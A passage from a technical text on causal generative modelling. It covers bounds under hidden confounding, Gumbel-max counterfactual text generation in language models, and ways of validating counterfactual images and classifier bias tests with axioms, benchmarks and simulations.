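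In another of their tests, a linear version with one code dimension too many sometimes converged to a wrong effect while fitting the data as well as a correct model. Larger versions usually avoided this error because training left the extra dimensions unused. But they also built an example with very noisy proxies where CEVAE failed unless it had an extra dimension. A researcher with real data can't tell from the fit which case applies. Learned latent variables may still work, but these experiments show that researchers who use a flexible network still need to know what kind of confounder is missing.

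### Reporting a range

Without a suitable graph, instrument or proxy, a researcher can still report the range of answers that fit the data. Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Generative Modeling for Confounding Robust Treatment Evaluation*, study this for numerical treatments and outcomes. In their example, a hidden $U$ follows a standard normal distribution, and

$$X := -\tfrac{1}{2}U, \qquad Y := -X^2 + U^2.$$

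Since $U = -2X$, the recorded data always satisfy $Y = 3X^2$. The equation $Y := \tfrac{3}{4}U^2$ gives the same data, but under this equation the treatment has no effect.

| | Average outcome at $X = 0$ | Average outcome at $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 0 | 3 |
| Intervention, original equation | 1 | 0 |
| Intervention, alternative equation | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A generator fitted to the records would show the outcome rising by 3, when in the original model the intervention lowers it by 1.

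Their method divides the population into a limited number of hidden types, each with its own typical treatments and its own curve relating treatment to outcome. They prove that, with enough types, such a model can match the recorded distribution and the average treatment effects of any SCM with these two variables as closely as desired. They then sample many models that fit the data, each giving a possible effect curve. In simulations with 100 observations, 10 types were too few for some problems, and the sampled curves missed part of the true behaviour. With 30 types, the results were consistent with the true effects in all the examples.

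The spread of the sampled curves also depends on the prior, the assumptions made about the curves before seeing any data. Each type appears at only a few treatment values, and elsewhere its curve comes mostly from the prior. More data would not remove this dependence, so a narrow band could reflect either informative data or an informative prior. *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) addresses a related problem for larger graphs. It gives each confounded group that contains an intervened variable a single hidden variable, so that the prior on hidden confounding can be uninformative, but each model then covers fewer interventions.

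Another option is to vary the assumed strength of the hidden confounding. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) fixes a correlation $\rho$ between the treatment noise and the outcome noise, fits a flow, and repeats this for other values of $\rho$. Suppose treatment and outcome are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. With $\rho = 0$, one more unit of treatment raises the outcome by 0.5. The effect is 0.28 with $\rho = 0.25$, 0.72 with $\rho = -0.25$, and 0 with $\rho = 0.5$. All these models fit the data equally well, but an expert may be able to say whether $\rho = 0.5$ is plausible.

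For images, a range is a varied set of pictures. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) introduces CauVaDE, which searches for different distributions of the hidden confounder that fit the data and generates images under an intervention from each. On coloured digits with an artificial confounder, the learned distributions differed from the true one, as expected, because the data do not determine it. The variety is a reason not to trust any single image, but the set is not a guaranteed bound because the search may miss the true distribution.

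## What is a counterfactual text?

A counterfactual text is either what a language model would have written if someone had changed the model or its prompt, or what a person would have written if some fact about the world had been different. The language model is the easier case because its mechanism is known. Anyone with access to the network can compute the probability of every possible next token before and after the change, so there is no hidden confounder and no causal graph to guess. The only thing missing is a rule for pairing each text written before the change with one written after it. Counterfactuals about a person's writing require all the usual causal assumptions, because nobody has the equations that produced a student's essay or a doctor's note.

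Both cases concern one existing text, unlike the doubly robust training that produced new Amazon reviews from a corrected population.

### Keeping the noise for one token

At each step, a language model's network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, turn this step into a structural equation with the Gumbel-max trick. They add an independent random number to each score, drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the model writes the token with the highest total:

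$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\ \big[\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\big].$$

Here $\ell_t(w)$ is the score of token $w$ at position $t$ and $U_t(w)$ is its noise. The tokens appear with exactly the model's usual probabilities, but all the randomness is in $U$, so a researcher can change the network and keep the same noise.

Suppose the model can write only A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and it wrote A. A change to the model then swaps these probabilities. With log-probabilities as scores, the change lowers A's score by 0.41 and raises B's by 0.41, so the same noise gives A again only if A's original lead, including the noise, was more than 0.81. A wins in 60% of noise draws before the change and 40% after it, and every draw that gives A after the change also gave A before it. Given that the model wrote A, keeping the noise therefore gives A again with probability $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$, compared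 with 0.4 for a fresh draw from the changed model.

### Recovering the noise behind a sentence

Usually nobody stored the noise. Hindsight sampling, which is abduction for text, draws noise values that could have produced an existing sentence. At each position it works as follows:

1. Draw the winning total, which belongs to the token in the sentence, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores. With log-probabilities as scores, this shift is zero.
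2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, and cut it off at the winning total so that no other token can win.
3. Subtract each token's score from its total, which leaves the noise.

Suppose token A wins with a total of 0.30 and token B has a total of −0.10. Subtracting each token's log-probability from its total gives noise of 0.81 for A and 0.82 for B. After the change, A's total is −0.11 and B's is 0.31, so the counterfactual token is B.

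The unchanged model reproduces the original sentence from the recovered noise. Many sets of noise values could have produced that sentence, so recovering the noise repeatedly and running a changed model on it can give several counterfactuals. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, avoid inferring the noise by building the Gumbel step into the sampler and storing the state of the random number generator. Replaying the stored state then gives a single counterfactual, but only for text that this sampler produced.

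### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used hindsight sampling on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B to test how precisely three common techniques change a model. The first, MEMIT, changes a fact by altering a small part of a network. They used it to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL, and koalas' habitat from Australia to New Zealand in another. The second, steering, shifts a network's internal activations as it generates text. They steered towards greater honesty and from male to female biographies. The third, instruction tuning, trains a model to follow requests.

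The original model first continued 500 prompts by up to 25 tokens. Each prompt was the first five words of a random Wikipedia sentence. These prompts rarely relate to the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should leave nearly all the continuations unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise technique, but its counterfactuals still differed from the originals by a normalised edit distance of 10–15%. In one case, instruction tuning replaced one false statement with another. Richard Joseph Grosh was an academic, but he was a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the original Llama 3's text and a politician in the tuned model's text.

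For the Louvre edit, they also collected 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. In the counterfactuals, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in 1308, and in its counterfactual, Pope Hadrian established it in 1108. MEMIT may have caused this change directly, or the model may already have associated Rome with popes.

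The edit distance doesn't separate the direct effect of an edit from its knock-on effects. Every token influences the probabilities of later ones, so one early difference can change the rest of a sentence. The noise is also tied to position, so if the counterfactual gains a token, everything after it is generated with noise recovered for a different word.

Chatzi and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when they changed the text instead of the model. Llama 3 had written a story about a Captain Lyra who reaches a treasure island and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and replayed the noise, the new story matched the original for a few sentences, then diverged, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. With fresh noise, the story diverged after only a few words. In a larger test with 4,000 altered outputs from each of two models, texts generated with replayed noise stayed closer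 to the originals than texts generated with fresh noise.

They also had Llama 3 generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and reran the generation with the same random noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose, although the median incomes of the fictional men and women were equal. These counterfactuals describe the model's behavior and are not evidence of what real people would earn.

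### Why Gumbel noise is an assumption

Other samplers produce the same probabilities. A common one draws a single number between 0 and 1, arranges the tokens in a fixed order, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the order affects the counterfactual. Their example, restated for tokens, has four options:

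| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the change | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability after the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the model wrote B, the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. After the change, that range belongs to C if the order is A, B, C, D, and to D if the order is A, B, D, C. The answer C is strange because the change made C less likely and left B's probability the same.

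Oberst and Sontag propose counterfactual stability to rule out such answers. If the model wrote $i$, its counterfactual token can be a different token $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the change. C's probability is multiplied by 0.83 and B's by 1, so stability excludes C. Gumbel noise always satisfies the condition, because with the noise fixed, one token can overtake another only if its score rises relative to the other's. In this example, it gives B again with probability 0.77 and D with probability 0.23.

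With two tokens, stability allows only one way to pair the outcomes, which gives the 2/3 in the earlier example. With three or more, it can allow many. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example, again restated here for tokens, in which the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The model wrote B, which is now impossible, so the counterfactual must be A or C.

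| Rule | Chance of C |
|---|---|
| One number, tokens in the order A, B, C | 75% |
| One number, tokens in the order B, A, C | 0% |
| Gumbel noise | 65% |
| Lally and colleagues' assumptions | 60% |
| Fresh draw from the changed model | 60% |

Both orderings satisfy stability here, as does Gumbel noise, so stability allows any value from 0% to 75%. Without stability, the range is 0% to 100%. Lally and colleagues add the assumption that a token the model could have written, but didn't, is no more likely in the counterfactual than in a fresh draw. This limits A to at most 40% and C to at most 60%, so their probabilities must be exactly 40% and 60%.

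Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise with a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from one shared distribution. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise makes this model match a language model's probabilities. This is a good reason to prefer Gumbel noise to other noise distributions in Thurstone's model, but not a reason to prefer it to a sampler that draws a single random number for each token it generates. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) offers a wider family of mechanisms to choose from.

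Stability can also be the wrong requirement. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, describe a treatment that changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from 20%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 20% and 60%. If doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, then a patient who had the "better" outcome without it could not have had the "bad" one with it. Stability allows this anyway, because the probability of "better" fell while that of "bad" stayed the same. Haugh and Singal conclude that stability must be justified by knowledge of the subject.

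### Replaying or simply rerunning

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that replaying noise is unnecessary when only the prompt changes. A language model's designers intend its sampling to be pure chance, and on that view the original output gives no information about what a different prompt would have produced. The counterfactual is whatever the model generates from the new prompt. This method gives 0.4 in the two-token example and works with models whose internals are private.

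This is the disagreement from the tutoring example, where someone who thought a pupil's score depended partly on fresh chance would not accept 57 as her counterfactual. Beckers also points out that a preference for similar outputs can mislead. Suppose a model picks one of 1,000 answers with equal probability under both prompts. Stability then makes the counterfactual answer always identical to the original. Someone looking for small changes to the prompt that would have changed the answer would therefore miss some of them.

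For people who want similar outputs, Beckers suggests discarding the tokens that stability excludes and sampling again from the rest. This avoids choosing a noise distribution, but it can distort the changed model's output probabilities. In the two-token example, a model that wrote A would write A again with probability 0.4, and one that wrote B would always write B. Averaged over both cases, A appears 24% of the time instead of the changed model's 40%. Gumbel noise and plain rerunning both give the correct 40%.

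Rerunning is enough to measure how a prompt affects behaviour overall. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edits prompts and compares how often a behaviour occurs before and after, with 30 percentage points as the threshold for a real change. This compares two interventional distributions, so it needs no pairing. Replay is useful for changing a few words of a particular text while keeping most of it, and the choice of noise model then determines which parts are kept.

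### What a student would have written

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a stand-in for a student to estimate how her summary would have read if she had understood the passage better. The method recovers the noise that would have made the model write her summary, changes the target score in the prompt, and generates a new summary with the same noise. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a counterfactual for the model and not for the student, who plans and revises and does not write by sampling.

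Their method also multiplies the recovered noise by a factor $\beta$, which they set to 0.1 for summaries. With the noise scaled down this much, the model might not reproduce the student's own summary even if the prompt stays the same. The output is therefore better understood as a controlled rewrite than as the result of abduction, action and prediction.

The study tested rewriting on summaries by pupils in grades 3 to 12. It measured validity, the agreement between the intended score and an automated grader's score, on a scale from −1 to 1. It also measured similarity, or how much of the original each rewrite kept, on a scale from 0 to 1.

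| Method | Similarity | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked for minimal edits | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for minimal edits | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown examples of each score | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to find and replace the relevant passages | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on scored summaries | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| The same trained model with replayed noise | 0.39 | 0.67 |

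Asking for minimal edits did not produce them. Sonnet kept more of the text and matched the intended scores better when told to find and replace the relevant passages, but it matched the scores best when shown examples of each score. Training accounts for most of the gain in validity, while replay adds some similarity with little downside. Four teachers compared 50 pairs of rewrites and, where they saw a difference, found the replayed one closer to the original 62% of the time, but they rated the replayed rewrites no more useful overall. Newer models may do better, but a rewrite that scores higher on similarity is not necessarily the summary the student would have written.

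### Changing one attribute on instruction

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual of a model's answer to a question as the answer with one attribute changed, everything that depends on that attribute changed too, and all other background factors kept the same. The paper calls this ideal intractable and approximates it by prompting a language model to rewrite the answer. Most counterfactual texts are also made by asking a language model to rewrite an existing text.

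The usual instruction is narrower. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts the model to change one concept and keep the rest of the question the same, so that "a gay man" becomes "a gay woman" when only gender changes. This works for testing whether a model's answer depends on gender, but it does not show how a real person's account would have read, because a different gender might have changed the events in it. We would need a causal graph to determine which other details should change, as with the grey hair in the edited portraits.

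Models don't always follow even the narrow instruction. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) limits unintended changes by having a model rewrite only selected sentences and copying the others back unchanged. It still has to filter out edits that fail to make the intended change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses "counterfactual" for the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's prediction. It scores rewrites on whether the prediction changes, how much of the input is preserved, and whether the edits fall on the parts that matter to the decision.

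*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses a language model to change the tone of transcripts of companies' calls with investors. A second model scores each version for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flags invented figures. The study keeps only the rewrites with the highest rating. This removes bad rewrites, but it may also exclude the calls whose tone is hardest to separate from their facts. An effect of tone measured on the remaining transcripts may therefore not hold for all calls.

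## How can a generated counterfactual be checked?

Neither score for the rewritten summaries compares a rewrite with the summary the student would have written, because nobody has that summary. Researchers who generate counterfactual images have the same problem, so they test for properties that every true counterfactual must have, or simulate data for which they know the true counterfactual.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

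David Galles and Judea Pearl proved in 1998 that the counterfactuals of every SCM obey three rules: composition, reversibility and effectiveness. The first two already appeared in the comparison of SCMs with potential outcomes. Effectiveness means that a variable set to a value takes that value.

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned these rules into tests for images. They treat a generator as a single function $f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}^*)$, which takes an image $x$, its parents $\mathrm{pa}$ and the parents' new values $\mathrm{pa}^*$, and returns the counterfactual image. If the true mechanism is invertible, a correct generator satisfies

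$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{composition:}\quad & f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}) = x,\\
\text{effectiveness:}\quad & \mathrm{Pa}\big(f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}^*)\big) = \mathrm{pa}^*,\\
\text{reversibility:}\quad & f\big(f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}^*), \mathrm{pa}^*, \mathrm{pa}\big) = x,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(\cdot)$ reads the parents off an image. For example, a request for glasses should produce glasses, a request that changes nothing should return the same photograph, and adding glasses and then removing them should restore the original.

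Trained generators meet these conditions only approximately, so the tests measure how far they fall short. Composition and reversibility are scored by the distance between the original image and the returned one, computed either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference that is 0 for identical images. For effectiveness, a separate model predicts the changed attribute from the generated image.

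On coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues compared a variational autoencoder with two deliberately useless generators. One always returned its input, so it had perfect composition and reversibility, but when asked for a different digit it showed the right one only 10.5% of the time. The other ignored its input and drew a new image with the requested attributes. It showed the right digit 97% of the time, but its composition error was 19.0. The autoencoder showed the right digit 98.7% of the time, with a composition error of 6.0. But when it was applied ten times in a row without changing any attributes, the digit gradually lost its identity and the composition error rose to 17.4, close to that of the generator that ignored its input.

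The effectiveness score is only as reliable as the predictor. When digit and colour were correlated in the predictor's training data, its accuracy on real digits fell from 99% to 91%. Resampling the training data to break the correlation raised accuracy to 97%. The ranking of the generators barely changed, so a less accurate predictor can still be used to compare methods, even if its absolute scores are unreliable.

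A correct model can fail a reversibility check. In the pass-or-fail version of the tutoring example, a pupil failed without tutoring and would probably have passed with it. If we then treat the pass as the observed result and ask what would have happened without tutoring, the correct model returns the original fail only about half the time, because about 49% of pupils who pass with tutoring would fail without it. Monteiro and colleagues note that researchers can rarely tell whether a real mechanism is invertible.

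The composition test also does not apply to every model. Some diffusion models use guidance, which strengthens the influence of the requested attributes as the image forms. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) does not evaluate composition because the test is ill-defined for samplers that use guidance.

### The image benchmark

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues compared three kinds of deep SCM on handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and brain scans. They dropped reversibility because some interventions cannot be undone. They added realism, measured by the Fréchet distance between generated and real images, and minimality, which checks that an edit changes no more than the request requires. The hierarchical autoencoder did best on most measures.

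*Causal-Adapter* (2025) has since improved on several of these results. It trains a small add-on network that feeds the attributes, and the causal relations between them, into a text-to-image diffusion model whose weights stay fixed. The table compares it with the benchmark's results. Effectiveness here is F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of requested attributes the predictor finds with the share of its findings that are right.

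| Measure | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | Adversarial network | Causal-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: composition, LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 | 0.017 |
| Faces: realism (lower is better) | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 | 8.2 |
| Faces: age changed, F1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Faces: beard changed, F1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Faces: baldness changed, F1 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
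| Brain scans: composition, LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.306 | 0.101 | 0.268 | 0.035 |
| Brain scans: error in ventricle volume (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The newer method improves most in image quality. Its edits of age and baldness succeed slightly less often than those of the hierarchical autoencoder, which had extra training against attribute predictors.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) studied the same four facial attributes in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* and measured an F1 of 0.25 for the hierarchical autoencoder's age edits and 0.12 for its baldness edits. The benchmark's scores were 0.65 and 0.61.

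### Why a wrong model can pass

In the two coin-flip models, treated outcomes equal $U$, and untreated outcomes equal $U - 1$ in one model and $-U$ in the other. For an untreated unit with an outcome of $-0.3$, both models return $-0.3$ if its treatment stays the same, so both pass composition. If we treat the unit, one model gives 0.7 and the other 0.3. Only treated units have outcomes above 0, so both pass effectiveness. If we then remove the treatment, both return to $-0.3$ and pass reversibility. Both models also pass all three tests on every other unit, so they both have perfect scores, although their counterfactuals differ.

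An invertible mechanism satisfies composition and reversibility automatically, so for a flow these scores measure numerical error and give no information about the pairing.

Monteiro and colleagues describe the three rules as necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model, citing a completeness theorem by Joseph Halpern. Roughly, completeness means that any set of answers that obeys the rules comes from some SCM, but not necessarily the one that produced the data. For example, both coin-flip models are valid SCMs, but at most one of them is right.

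Wu and colleagues, whose variational causal inference method scores well on these tests, reach a similar conclusion. They call the measures inconclusive unless one model does best on all three. Even that model could have the wrong pairing. Detecting this requires a direct check of the pairing, such as training a second model whose counterfactuals differ from the first's as much as the data allow, or comparing the implied noise of treated and untreated patients within covariate groups.

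### Inversion and abduction in pretrained generators

Many recent methods edit images with a large generator pretrained for another purpose. They run it backwards from the image to a noise value, then forwards with new attributes, and often call the backward run abduction. Vishnubhatla and colleagues distinguish abduction, which infers the distribution of a stated SCM's noise given the observations, from inversion, which takes any generator and finds a value from which it approximately reproduces the image.

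The two coincide when the generator was trained as the SCM's image mechanism. A frozen text-to-image model was not trained this way. Its noise value depends on how the network happened to learn to generate images, and is not guaranteed to represent what would have stayed the same about the person.

They also prove that attribute-based scores cannot distinguish certain methods. They split a method into a part that computes the new attributes from the causal graph and a part that renders the image. A rendering method is faithful if every image it returns has exactly the requested attributes. Two faithful methods given the same requests produce the same attributes for every image, so any score that depends only on the attributes before and after the edit is the same for both.

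Suppose we ask what a woman would look like at 70. One method ages her own face, and another returns a different 70-year-old woman with the same listed attributes. Both have perfect effectiveness because both show the requested age. Real generators make only part of the requested change, so their effectiveness scores can differ. The difference shows how much of the change each one made, but not which one preserved the woman's identity.

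To test whether inversion helps in practice, Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared it with an existing editing method that never computes a noise value for the photograph. At each step, this method adds random noise to the original, uses the network to predict a direction of change under the old attributes and another under the new ones, and shifts the image by the difference. If the attributes are the same, the difference is zero and the image does not change, so the method satisfies composition exactly.

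Both methods used the same frozen model, Stable Diffusion 3, on celebrity photographs. The distance is LPIPS between the edited and original photographs.

| Change requested | F1 with inversion | F1 without inversion | Distance with inversion | Distance without inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Beard | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
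| Baldness | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With inversion, the harder edits succeeded more often, but the photographs changed far more. The small distance for baldness without inversion is not a sign of success, because the edit almost never happened. Vishnubhatla and colleagues suggest that it failed because bald people are rare in the frozen model's training images.

The trade-off mostly disappeared with a smaller model trained on the face photographs themselves. With equal computation, the method without inversion had the higher F1 for all four attributes and stayed closer to the original for three of them. But this model produced similar faces for many requests, whichever photograph it started from, and neither score reflected this failure.

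On brain scans from 91 people, they set the target ventricle volume at the 95th percentile. Inversion produced 82% of the requested increase in volume, compared with 47% without it. It also distorted the scans more before making any change (an LPIPS of 0.051 against 0.022), and 15 of its 273 outputs were badly distorted, compared with none without inversion.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues then restored the original volume. The result was 0.43 from the original scan with inversion and 0.05 without it. They connect this gap to their composition proof, but the proof covers only requests that change nothing. Undoing an edit means requesting a different value for an already altered scan, so the experiment tests reversibility. A method that makes smaller changes also has less to undo, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because with inversion the restored scans were about three times as far from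 the originals as a typical edited scan was.

Inversion would be the better choice here for a clinician who needs the full change, but not for one who needs the rest of the anatomy unchanged. These scores don't measure whether the new ventricles have the shape this patient's ventricles would have had.

### Data with known answers

Simulated data pair every record with its true counterfactual. They can also reveal an error in the causal graph that effectiveness scores on real images can miss. If the graph implies the wrong attributes and the generator renders them perfectly, the generator's effectiveness score is still perfect.

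*Causal-Adapter* shows the difference with synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and the shadow they cast, where physics determines the correct shadow. When the researchers moved the light, the error in shadow length was 0.05 with the correct graph, 0.10 with a wrong one and 0.24 with none. When they moved the pendulum, the error in its angle was about 0.01 with either graph. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) also checks its medical image methods on digits with known causal effects, and its causal method did worse when the researchers reversed arrows in the graph. They could not make the same check on real scans.

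Semi-simulated data combine real covariates with invented outcomes. The most common example, IHDP, comes from a randomised trial that gave premature babies with low birth weight intensive childcare and home visits. To imitate biased records, the dataset's creator removed the treated children of non-white mothers, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children. A formula then generates 100 versions of both outcomes, with and without treatment, for every child. Researchers still use IHDP, for instance in *B-SLIM* (2026).

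Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, asked why neural networks beat causal forests, a method based on decision trees, by a wide margin on IHDP. Part of the answer is the formula. With $x$ for a child's covariates, the average outcomes are

$$\mu_0(x) = e^{(x + A)\beta} \ \text{ without treatment}, \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\beta - \omega \ \text{ with treatment},$$

where $A$, $\beta$ and $\omega$ are constants within each version. The effect is the difference between an exponential curve and a straight line, which is hard to estimate directly, as causal forests do. When Curth and van der Schaar added $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, the effect became the simple linear function $x\beta - \omega$. Causal forests then did best throughout, and neural networks lost their clear advantage.

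A few extreme versions dominate the usual average error because the spread of the true effects across children ranges from 0.04 in one version to 51.5 in another.

IHDP scores, however they are averaged, also give no indication of how a method would handle a hidden confounder. The benchmark's outcomes depend only on the recorded covariates and fresh noise, so the independence half of strong ignorability holds by construction.

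One response is to sample many simulators instead of relying on one. Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) built *CausalProfiler*, a tool that samples random SCMs within limits the researcher sets, such as the number of variables and the form of the mechanisms. It generates data and questions from each SCM and computes the true answers. All the SCMs the team checked obeyed the three rules exactly, as Galles and Pearl's theorem requires, however much their counterfactuals differed.

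They compared four methods for estimating average effects on 500 random SCMs of each kind. On linear SCMs, a method based on diffusion models had the lowest average error, 0.15 against 0.42 to 0.46 for the others, although its error once reached 34. On SCMs made of small neural networks, it had the highest average error, 0.028 against 0.009 to 0.016. With 50 observations per dataset instead of 1,000, its error on larger SCMs of this kind nearly tripled, while the error of the neural causal models described earlier stayed at about 0.010.

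These results help a researcher who knows which kind of SCM resembles their problem. Panayiotou and colleagues warn that observational data alone do not determine this. They also note that when a question is not identifiable, the error partly measures how well a method's inductive biases match the simulator. A low error on such a question would not carry over to a real mechanism of another kind.

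### Comparison with a randomised trial

Researchers can check an interventional distribution by running a trial. In the hospital example, the records fit a recovery rate of either 70% or 62% if every patient were treated. A trial that treated 500 randomly chosen patients from the same population would estimate the rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is enough to tell the two apart. For a generator of tumour sizes or scans, researchers can compare the whole distribution of outputs, not just the average, with the outcomes in the trial's treated group.

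Such trials are expensive and often small, and some would be unethical. A cheaper check starts from a completed trial and removes participants in a non-random way. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) does this with ACTG-175, an HIV trial, by excluding people according to their symptoms at enrolment. If researchers keep the real outcomes, they can train a generator on the remaining, biased sample and compare its output with the full trial. This tests how well the method corrects a bias whose source the researchers chose, so it gives little evidence of how the method would handle hidden confounders in ordinary hospital records.

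Even a very large trial does not determine which outcome under treatment goes with which outcome under control, as in the coin-flip example, so a generator can match the trial's results perfectly and still give the wrong counterfactual for each patient.

### Using counterfactual images to test a classifier

Researchers already use generated counterfactuals as a measuring instrument. In September 2026, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, used them to test whether classifiers that detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, rely on a patient's age or sex. For each chest X-ray, a deep SCM generated 16 versions, covering both sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90, while keeping the patient's disease status and inferred noise. The marginalised prediction for patient $i$ is the average

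$$\bar p_i = E_{\tilde a \sim q}\big[g(\tilde x_i(\tilde a))\big],$$

where $g$ is the classifier's predicted probability of disease, $\tilde x_i(\tilde a)$ is the X-ray with age and sex set to $\tilde a$, and $q$ gives the 16 combinations equal weight. They also measured the flip rate, the share of generated versions for which the classifier's decision differed from its decision on the original.

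Researchers planted biases of increasing strength in a classifier to see which measures would change. In one case they raised its score for female patients in three steps. The ordinary loss on real X-rays barely changed over the first two steps, from 0.444 to 0.445 and 0.443, then rose to 0.502 at the third. The loss of the marginalised predictions rose at every step, from 0.501 to 0.612, 0.629 and 0.677. Over nine such steps with three kinds of bias, the ordinary loss rose in 6.3 on average and the marginalised loss in 8.3. Measures of how much predictions varied across versions also tracked the accuracy gap between patient groups, and they need no disease labels.

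The planted biases are good evidence that the measures rise with bias, but the absolute values are harder to interpret. When the researchers trained the classifier on X-rays from one hospital and tested it on another's, the flip rate was 14% before they planted any bias. Either the classifier already used age and sex, or the generator changed something else in the images.

Invalid counterfactuals can make a classifier look more or less biased than it is. Suppose a faultless classifier is tested on 100 patients with effusion, and the generator accidentally erases the fluid in 10 of them when it changes their sex. The classifier correctly changes its answer for those 10, and the test counts this as a 10% flip rate caused by bias. Now suppose a biased classifier would change its answer for 40 of the 100 patients, but the generator returns the original X-ray unchanged for half of those 40. The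 flip rate falls from 40% to 20%, which understates the bias. Chest X-ray models described earlier made both kinds of error.

The measures also differ in what they require of the generator. The average loss over all generated images requires only the right distribution of X-rays for each combination of age, sex and disease. The flip rate compares versions of one patient's X-ray, so it requires each image to be paired with the right counterfactual for that patient. If the generator changes a woman's sex to male by producing an unrelated man's X-ray, the classifier's answer may change because of differences unrelated to sex.

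More test images do not remove such errors. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that, if the SCM is correct, generating a version of every patient as a member of a rare group can estimate the group's average prediction more precisely than using its few real patients. Suppose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the group has 100 patients out of 5,000, and the generator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is then 0.03 with the real patients and about 0.004 with the generated ones. If the generator also shifts every prediction by 0.05, the estimate is off by 0.05 however many images are generated.

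Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the measures alongside validation of the generator and testing on data from other hospitals. One easy check is to test composition by regenerating each X-ray with age and sex unchanged and counting how often the classifier's decision flips. Any of these flips come from the generator.
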